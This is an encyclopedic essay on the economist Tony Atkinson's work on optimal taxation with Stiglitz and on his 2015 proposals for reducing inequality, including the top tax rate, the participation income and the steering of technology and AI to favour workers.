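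How far the rates move depends on income inequality and on society's aversion to it, the ε of Atkinson's index. Stiglitz (2017) notes in *Pareto Efficient Taxation and Expenditures* that the 1972 results are probably still relevant in developing countries, where income tax plays little part.

### The 1976 theorem

Rich countries use income taxes partly to redistribute, and Atkinson and Stiglitz were never satisfied with a result that left these taxes out. In 1971 the economist James Mirrlees had shown how to design the best income tax when a government can see what people earn but not how able they are. If the tax on high earnings is too heavy, able people will work less and pay the same tax as those who could not have earned more. The government has to limit how much it redistributes so that able people do not benefit from working less.

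In *The Design of Tax Structure* (1976), Atkinson and Stiglitz combined an income tax of this kind with taxes on goods. What people buy can reveal something about their ability, and a government can generally use this information to redistribute more efficiently. The Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem states the conditions under which the information does not help.

The government gains nothing by taxing goods at different rates if three conditions hold. It must be free to set whatever income tax it likes at each level of income. People must have the same tastes and differ only in how much they can earn per hour. How they divide their spending among goods must not depend on how many hours they work. Economists call this last condition separability and write a person's welfare as *U*(*u*(*C*), *L*), where *C* is everything the person consumes and *L* is the amount of work. A single rate on all goods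 does no harm, since it works like a tax on wages.

Suppose two people each earn £30,000 a year, one by working 2,000 hours at £15 an hour and the other by working 1,000 hours at £30. If they pay the same income tax, have the same tastes and do not let their hours affect what they buy, they will buy the same goods. The government therefore cannot learn more about their ability by looking at their purchases as well as their income.

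Taxing goods at different rates still does harm, because it distorts what people buy. Suppose people with £20,000 left after income tax each pay £1,000 a year in perfume tax. If the government replaced that tax with £1,000 more in income tax, they could still afford everything they bought before. But perfume would be cheaper relative to other goods, so they could spend the same money in a way that suited them better. The government could therefore take perhaps £1,050 instead and leave them no worse off. This is true of everyone with that income, however many hours they work, so nobody has a reason to work more or less. The government can do the same at every other income and raise more revenue.

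The result was stronger than Atkinson and Stiglitz had expected, but they never thought separability was realistic. Stiglitz gives the example of skis, which are of little use to someone with no free time. Of the two people who earn £30,000, the one who works 1,000 hours is likely to spend more on skiing. A tax on skis therefore falls more heavily on able people who choose to work less, which allows the government to redistribute more through the income tax. Without separability, a government may want to tax some goods and subsidise others, but for reasons unrelated to Ramsey's elasticities.

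### The argument over taxing interest

Economists can treat spending now and spending later as two different goods. Someone who saves £100 for forty years at 4% interest ends up with £480. If the government takes a quarter of the interest each year, the saver earns 3% and ends up with £326. The tax has taken about a third of what the saver could have spent later, while someone who spends the £100 at once pays nothing. A tax on interest therefore taxes the two goods at different rates, and under the theorem's conditions a government should not tax interest.

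Opponents of taxes on capital seized on this result. Stiglitz writes in Aaberge and colleagues that he and Atkinson had set out to stop people misusing Ramsey's theory and had created a worse problem, because not taxing interest is "obviously regressive". They spent a lot of time explaining why their model did not support leaving interest untaxed. In 2014 Atkinson wrote that they had meant the result as a benchmark, to show when taxes on capital are desirable, and that others had "much misused" it "as a blanket support for zero capital taxation". Opponents also had support from a 1986 result by Christophe Chamley, who used a quite different model, in which people live for ever, and concluded that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. Stiglitz replies that when generations overlap, this result too depends on separability.

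Rejecting separability is not enough to justify a tax on interest, because a government should tax saving if people who work less also tend to save more for retirement, but subsidise it if they tend to save less. The case for taxing capital therefore depends mainly on whether the theorem's other conditions hold.

One of these assumptions is that everyone has the same tastes. If people with high earning power are also more patient, they will save more than others on the same income, so their savings will be a clue to their ability. Taxing those savings can then help the government redistribute.

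People also differ in what they inherit. Two people on the same salary will spend and save differently if one has inherited a fortune. Cremer, Pestieau and Rochet proved in *Direct versus indirect taxation* (2001) that taxing goods at different rates remains useful, even with separability, when people differ in both earning power and endowments and the government can observe neither. Stiglitz thinks the real argument for taxing capital is almost certainly that people differ in inheritance, luck and the ability to earn high returns.

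He makes that argument with a model of two classes. Workers save only for their retirement, while capitalists live off their wealth and leave it to their children. If capitalists keep their wealth invested only if it earns at least 4% after tax, a 1% annual tax on it means it must earn 5% before tax. Businesses then use less capital, each worker produces less and wages fall. Handing the revenue to workers can therefore leave them worse off, but spending it on education can make them better off if the education raises their productivity enough.

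In this model, the optimal tax on capital is positive only if education is productive enough and society cares enough about equality. Stiglitz assumes that an extra pound for a capitalist has almost no social value. In his slides for a seminar in Atkinson's memory, *The Optimal Tax on Capital is Greater than Zero*, he wrote that he believed Atkinson would have agreed with the result. Atkinson's published remarks on the theory were more cautious. In 1980 he and the Norwegian economist Agnar Sandmo found it hard to make a strong case either for taxing only what people spend or for taxing interest at the same rate as wages.

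Atkinson and Stiglitz also assumed in 1976 that taxes do not change the gap between skilled and unskilled wages. But if a government taxes goods made mostly by skilled workers, demand for those workers falls and the gap narrows. A skilled worker then has to work more hours to earn what an unskilled worker earns, and so has less reason to pretend to be unskilled. This allows the income tax to redistribute more. Building on earlier work by Stiglitz, Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that such taxes can be worthwhile even with separability, although they make production less efficient. Stiglitz takes this as support for policies that make incomes more equal before tax, which Atkinson also emphasised in his 2015 book.

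### *Lectures on Public Economics*

The 1972 and 1976 papers helped persuade Atkinson and Stiglitz to write *Lectures on Public Economics* (1980). Until then, the standard text was Richard Musgrave's *The Theory of Public Finance* (1959). By the 1970s, economists had separate bodies of theory on taxes, public goods and how governments make decisions, some of them older than Musgrave's book. Atkinson and Stiglitz wanted to combine these into one account of how policy affects households, firms and markets. They called the book *Lectures* because they did not think they had a full theory of the public sector.

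As Atkinson and Stiglitz worked together, they became more aware that the best tax depends on which taxes a government can collect. Stiglitz later gave the example of poor countries where officials cannot observe what farmers sell to one another. A tax on fertiliser makes farming less efficient, but it may still be worth having because the government cannot tax the crops.

Atkinson and Stiglitz talked for years about a new edition of their book but never wrote one. For the 2015 reissue they added a preface on what they would have changed, partly in response to behavioural economics, and they launched the reissue together that June at an economics festival in Trento. By then Atkinson had come to think that the general equilibrium theory behind much of the book, in which all markets balance at once, rested on assumptions that were much too narrow. He and Nicholas Stern discussed a "dynamic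 public economics", which would study how institutions and behaviour change and how quickly. Atkinson had complained in 1969 that growth theorists neglected the speed of change.

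## The 2015 proposals for reducing inequality and guiding technology

*Inequality: What Can Be Done?* appeared in 2015, a year after the English edition of Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* made inequality a subject of wide public debate. Atkinson admired Piketty's book but told Parramore that it "was not about solutions". He had published twelve proposals in *After Piketty?* (2014). The 2015 book has fifteen, along with five "ideas to pursue" that he thought needed more study, such as an annual wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations.

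Atkinson argued that rising inequality was not inevitable, mainly on the evidence that inequality had fallen before. Between 1945 and the late 1970s, the Gini coefficient dropped by at least four percentage points in eight European countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Governments built welfare states in those years and paid for them with progressive taxes. Wages took a growing share of national income, and wealth became less concentrated. The richest 1% of Swedes owned 38% of personal wealth in 1945 and 17% by the late 1970s. Some governments also controlled pay directly. In 1975 Britain limited pay rises to a flat £6 a week, which meant a much larger percentage rise for a cleaner than for a manager.

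Atkinson wanted to revive some old policies, including an income tax relief for earnings that Britain had until 1973. The University of Manchester's *Inequality what is to be done* (2015) reported that some critics accused him of trying to turn the clock back to the 1970s. But he warned that the post-war measures might no longer be desirable or even possible, because of globalisation, slow growth and the growing use of machines in place of workers.

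To explain the effect of those machines, he used a model from the American economist Lawrence Summers. Suppose a robot costs £40,000 a year and does the work of two people. If the wage went above £20,000, firms would buy robots instead of hiring people, so wages rise with the economy only until they reach that level. From then on, the gains from growth go to the owners of capital. If engineers design a robot that does the work of four people for the same money, the wage limit falls to £10,000. If they instead double what each worker can do, it rises to £40,000. Atkinson argued that somebody decides which of these the engineers work on.

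### The fifteen proposals

Atkinson numbered his proposals as follows, here in shortened form and grouped by field.

| Field | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Technology and bargaining power | 1. Encourage innovation that makes workers more employable and keeps human contact in services. 2. Consider distribution in competition policy, let trade unions negotiate on equal terms, and set up a Social and Economic Council. |
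| Employment and pay | 3. Set a target for unemployment and guarantee a public job at the minimum wage. 4. Raise the minimum wage to a living wage and agree a code for higher pay. |
| Capital | 5. Guarantee small savers a return above inflation. 6. Pay everyone a minimum inheritance at adulthood. 7. Create a public Investment Authority. |
| Taxation | 8. Raise income tax in steps to a top rate of 65%. 9. Give a tax discount on the first band of earnings. 10. Tax people on the gifts and inheritances they receive over their lives. 11. Base property tax on current values. |
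| Social security | 12. Pay a much higher Child Benefit for every child, and tax it. 13. Introduce a participation income. 14. As an alternative to 13, strengthen social insurance. |
| Aid | 15. Raise rich countries' aid target to 1% of national income. |

Some of the proposals depend on each other. For example, Atkinson expected critics to object that a living wage would lead employers to replace workers with robots faster, and the job guarantee was partly a response to that objection.

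The minimum inheritance is an old idea. In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed paying everyone £15 at the age of 21, about half of what a farm labourer earned in a year. According to the RSA (2015), a British society that promotes social reform, Atkinson suggested £10,000, paid for by reforming inheritance tax. Britain taxes the estate as a whole, so the bill is usually the same however many people share it. Under Atkinson's Proposal 10, heirs would each pay according to how much they had received over their lifetimes, so a rich family could reduce the tax by spreading its money more widely. Atkinson objected to how unequal inheritance was, not to inheritance itself. He also wanted to move money from his own generation to younger ones, who could no longer count on being better off than their parents.

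The Investment Authority would also give the public a share of profits, by owning property and company shares on behalf of the state. If capital's share of national income rose, some of the gain would then go to everyone. Since the 1980s, British governments had sold much of what the state owned. Rebuilding the state's wealth would require budget surpluses, and Atkinson accepted that this meant higher taxes.

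Atkinson proposed a participation income to address the problems he had seen in a basic income since the 1960s. Adults would qualify by working, looking for work, studying, caring for someone or volunteering regularly, as would people too ill or disabled to do so. It would add to existing benefits without replacing them all. Critics object that officials would have to check what people do and that some vulnerable people would fail the test. Atkinson replied that every such payment has a condition. A basic income usually goes to citizens, which would exclude many foreign residents and probably break EU law. This is a fair point about who gets left out, but citizenship is much easier to check than volunteering.

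### Guiding technological change

In *Tony Atkinson and What Can Be Done About Inequality*, Kanbur (2017) called Proposal 1 perhaps the most radical of the fifteen. Economists usually take new technology as given, work out how it affects wages, and then suggest taxes and benefits to offset those effects. Atkinson had rejected taking technology as given since 1969, when he and Stiglitz argued that research improves particular techniques, so someone has to choose which techniques to improve.

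Governments already make many of the choices that guide technology. They pay for basic research that companies later turn into products, as happened with the internet. They also buy equipment for hospitals and schools, and regulate what companies may sell. Atkinson wanted them to consider the effect on inequality each time, and wrote that "it is not evident that this happens at present". He thought a science minister could do as much about inequality as a minister for social security.

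He gave two reasons not to leave the matter to companies. First, they may prefer robots to more productive workers because robots do not go on strike. Second, customers often buy a product together with a service, such as advice on how to use it. If they cannot buy the two separately, the market may not supply the right amount of each.

Proposal 1 would not protect every job. In a 2015 lecture at the RSA, Atkinson gave the example of car paint shops, where the work is harmful and robots do it better. He contrasted this with delivering meals to housebound elderly people. Drones could do that too, but many of these people are lonely, and the visit is an essential part of the service for them. A council will find drones more efficient if it counts only the meals, but may not if it also values the conversation. Atkinson's 2005 review of government output made a similar argument, that statisticians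 should allow for the quality of a service. He worried that spending cuts would lead councils to ignore the human part of the service, and so move income from workers to the owners of machines.

### Can officials choose well?

*AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues that officials do not know enough to steer technology. In support, it quotes Theodore Maiman, the inventor of the laser, who in 1964 called it "a solution seeking a problem". Officials would have to predict whether an invention will replace workers or help them, how far it will reduce costs, whether lower costs will create jobs elsewhere, and what later inventions it will make possible. Large companies, which know more than their regulators, might also end up writing the rules.

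The essay's best example is the mechanical telephone switch, which put many American women out of work as operators. Many of them were still worse off years later, but young women who entered the labour market afterwards found other jobs, and the switches led to modern telecommunications. EIG concludes that governments should leave the technology alone and help the workers who lose their jobs.

This is a strong objection to forecasting an invention's effect on the whole labour market, but it is much weaker against Atkinson's own example, because a council can decide that a visit is worth paying for without predicting anything about drones. EIG also accepts that governments shape technology when they fund research, but points out that grant reviewers don't ask about the demand for labour, which was Atkinson's complaint too.

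Artificial intelligence has sharpened the dispute. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes people's skills more valuable by expanding what they can do. Two of the three AI tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance could each save an airline money but have opposite effects on the value of a mechanic's training. One reduces it by guiding "any kid with a screwdriver" through each repair. The other increases it by suggesting tests to a trained mechanic and generating realistic faults to practise on.

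Acemoglu and colleagues describe five kinds of technology, of which only the kind that creates new tasks for people is always pro-worker. Computer networks and automatic lighting, for example, gave electricians new and more skilled work. They argue that companies invest too little in such technology, partly because automation is more profitable and partly because AI developers see machines that outperform people as the highest goal. Their nine remedies include public grants, changes to the tax code and a focus on health care and education. They also expect AI to be better at helping experts than at replacing them because it makes mistakes, but this argument weakens as AI becomes more accurate.

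In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans finds their definition confused. He points out that a skill earns high pay partly because it is scarce, so a tool that lets more people do skilled work can cut the pay of those who could already do it. Universal schooling did the same to people who could already read, and nobody thinks it was bad for workers. Gans wants economists to start by identifying something the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. That is reasonable, and Atkinson's drone example comes closer to doing this than the aircraft tools do, because he had argued that the market may undersupply human contact.

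A country that steers technology alone also faces competition from abroad. If it stops funding research on robots, its companies can import them, and if it stops companies from using robots, foreign rivals may undercut those companies. Atkinson's general reply, in the slides for his LSE lecture *Inequality* (2015), was that countries are "not simply passive agents" in the world economy, but this does not establish how much a country would lose. The loss is probably smallest in services that people have to receive where they live, such as care and teaching, where a government is often the main buyer. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, recommends using public purchasing to draw AI developers towards the most valuable uses, which Britain could do without waiting for other countries.

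Another alternative is to let technology develop freely and redistribute the gains. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which AI raises the wages of workers it helps and lowers the wages of those it replaces. Total output grows, so a tax on the first group can compensate the second and leave everyone better off. But the model assumes that taxes do not affect how much people work, and the second group gains only if the government makes the payments.

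Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, show how the choice depends on these conditions. The less efficient a country's safety net, the more it gains from steering. As machines reduce the value of labour, steering at first becomes more useful, but past a certain point labour is worth so little that redistribution works better, and the remaining reason to steer is to improve people's lives in other ways. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests that applicants for public research money could be required to assess how their work would affect different kinds of workers. This would put Atkinson's proposal into practice fairly directly. Atkinson never saw steering and redistribution as alternatives, and half of his programme consists of taxes and benefits.

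### The 65% top rate

If the top rate of tax is too high, people report less income and the government collects less. The Mirrlees Review, a study of British taxation led by James Mirrlees, put the income tax rate that raises the most money at 40%. It influenced the chancellor, George Osborne, who cut the top rate from 50% to 45% in 2013. Atkinson proposed a top rate of 65%.

The usual formula for the rate that raises the most from top incomes is

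*τ* = 1/(1 + *αe*)

where *α* is Pareto's number, which is lower when top incomes are more spread out, and *e* is the percentage by which reported income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra pound. If *α* is 2 and *e* is 0.5, the best rate is 50%. If *e* is 0.25, it is 67%. This is the total of all taxes on an extra pound, including national insurance and VAT, so the income tax rate has to be lower.

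Kanbur sets out Atkinson's four replies to the 40% estimate. The first was that nobody knows *e* with any precision. Atkinson also argued that the Review's assumptions about other taxes all left as little room as possible for income tax. Both replies suggest that 40% may be too low, but neither shows that 65% is right. With *α* at 2, a rate of 65% raises the most revenue only if *e* is about 0.27, and *e* would have to be even lower to leave room for other taxes.

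His third reply was that some of what top earners gain when their taxes fall comes from other people. Two entrepreneurs "may be fishing in the same pool", so if one earns more, the other earns less and pays less tax. The formula leaves out this effect. Its importance depends on how much top pay comes at other people's expense, which is hard to measure.

Finally, Atkinson thought that a tax system should be fair as well as raise money. Universal Credit, the benefit Britain was then introducing, took away up to 65p of each extra pound a poor person earned, and he saw no reason for the rich to keep more of each extra pound they earned. Someone could accept this argument even if a top tax rate of 65% raised less money than one of 40%, but there would then be less money for Child Benefit and the rest of the programme.

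### What the package would do

Atkinson estimated the effect of his tax and benefit proposals in Britain using tax-benefit microsimulation, which applies proposed rules to a sample of real households. In his 2015 lecture he reported that the proposals would cut both the Gini coefficient and the poverty rate by four percentage points. Atkinson, Leventi and colleagues (2017) examined the proposals in more detail in *Reducing poverty and inequality through tax-benefit reform and the minimum wage*. His co-authors, including Holly Sutherland, finished the paper after his death.

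They used a survey of 25,200 households from 2009–10, adjusted incomes to 2014–15 levels and applied the tax and benefit rules with the computer model EUROMOD. The book's version left a surplus of £2.5 billion for other proposals, such as the minimum inheritance and the job guarantee, but the 2017 version left none.

Both variants include the 65% top rate and raise Child Benefit for a first child from £20.50 to £89.15 a week. One also increases the basic state pension by a quarter and unemployment insurance by 56%. The other pays adults a participation income of £75 a week, but abolishes the tax-free allowance and adds five points to every income tax rate below the top one.

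| | 2014 system | Stronger social insurance | Participation income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.319 | 0.289 | 0.262 |
| Atkinson index (ε = 0.5) | 0.085 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| People in poverty | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| Children in poverty | 16.1% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Households gaining at least 5% | – | 34% | 42% |
| Households losing at least 5% | – | 10% | 21% |
| Average loss from an extra pound earned | 36p | 41p | 48p |
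| Average share of pay lost by taking a job | 51% | 63% | 45% |

The participation income reduces poverty more because it reaches people who have no insurance benefits and those who do not claim means-tested ones. It also leaves more people worse off, including some on low incomes, who would pay tax from the first pound of income. Few pensioners would gain much, since the new payment only tops up state pensions that are below its level.

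The survey did not show who would meet the participation condition, so Atkinson and colleagues assumed that every adult would receive the payment. Their results therefore apply to a small basic income. If some people did not meet the condition, the scheme would cost less and probably reduce poverty by less.

All the figures also assume that people work and claim benefits exactly as before, but the last two rows of the table show that their incentives would change. With a participation income, people keep less of each extra pound they earn, so some might work fewer hours, but they lose less by taking a job, so others might start work. Stronger social insurance weakens both incentives on average. The figures also assume that the rich do not respond to the 65% rate by reporting less income. If they did, the package might no longer pay for itself, so the dispute over the top rate also affects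 estimates of the package's cost.

Atkinson and colleagues also estimated the effect of raising the minimum wage from £6.31 an hour to the living wage, then £9.15 in London and £7.85 elsewhere. More than a quarter of earners would get a pay rise, but the Gini coefficient would fall only from 0.319 to 0.317. Many low-paid people live in households with average incomes, and poorer households lose some of the rise through lower benefits.

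### Which proposals have governments adopted?

*Sir Anthony Atkinson and the curious optimism of the godfather of inequality* (Chu, 2015) recounts that Atkinson pointed to precedents when Chu told him his ideas had no chance of becoming policy. An American law of 1978 allowed the federal government to create a "reservoir" of public jobs, and Boris Johnson, then Mayor of London, had called for a British sovereign wealth fund. Britain had also tried a form of minimum inheritance. From 2005 the Labour government paid into a savings account for each child, but the coalition that followed ended the scheme.

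The living wage came closest to adoption. In July 2015 Osborne announced a higher minimum wage, initially limited to people aged 25 and over, and Atkinson told Parramore that this gave him hope. The increase was smaller than he had proposed, and there is no evidence that his book prompted it. By his own estimates, a living wage was among the less effective ways to reduce inequality. Britain has not adopted the 65% tax rate, the participation income or the minimum inheritance. It has moved away from his target for aid, cutting aid spending from 0.7% of national income to 0.5% in 2021 and later announcing a further cut to 0.3%.
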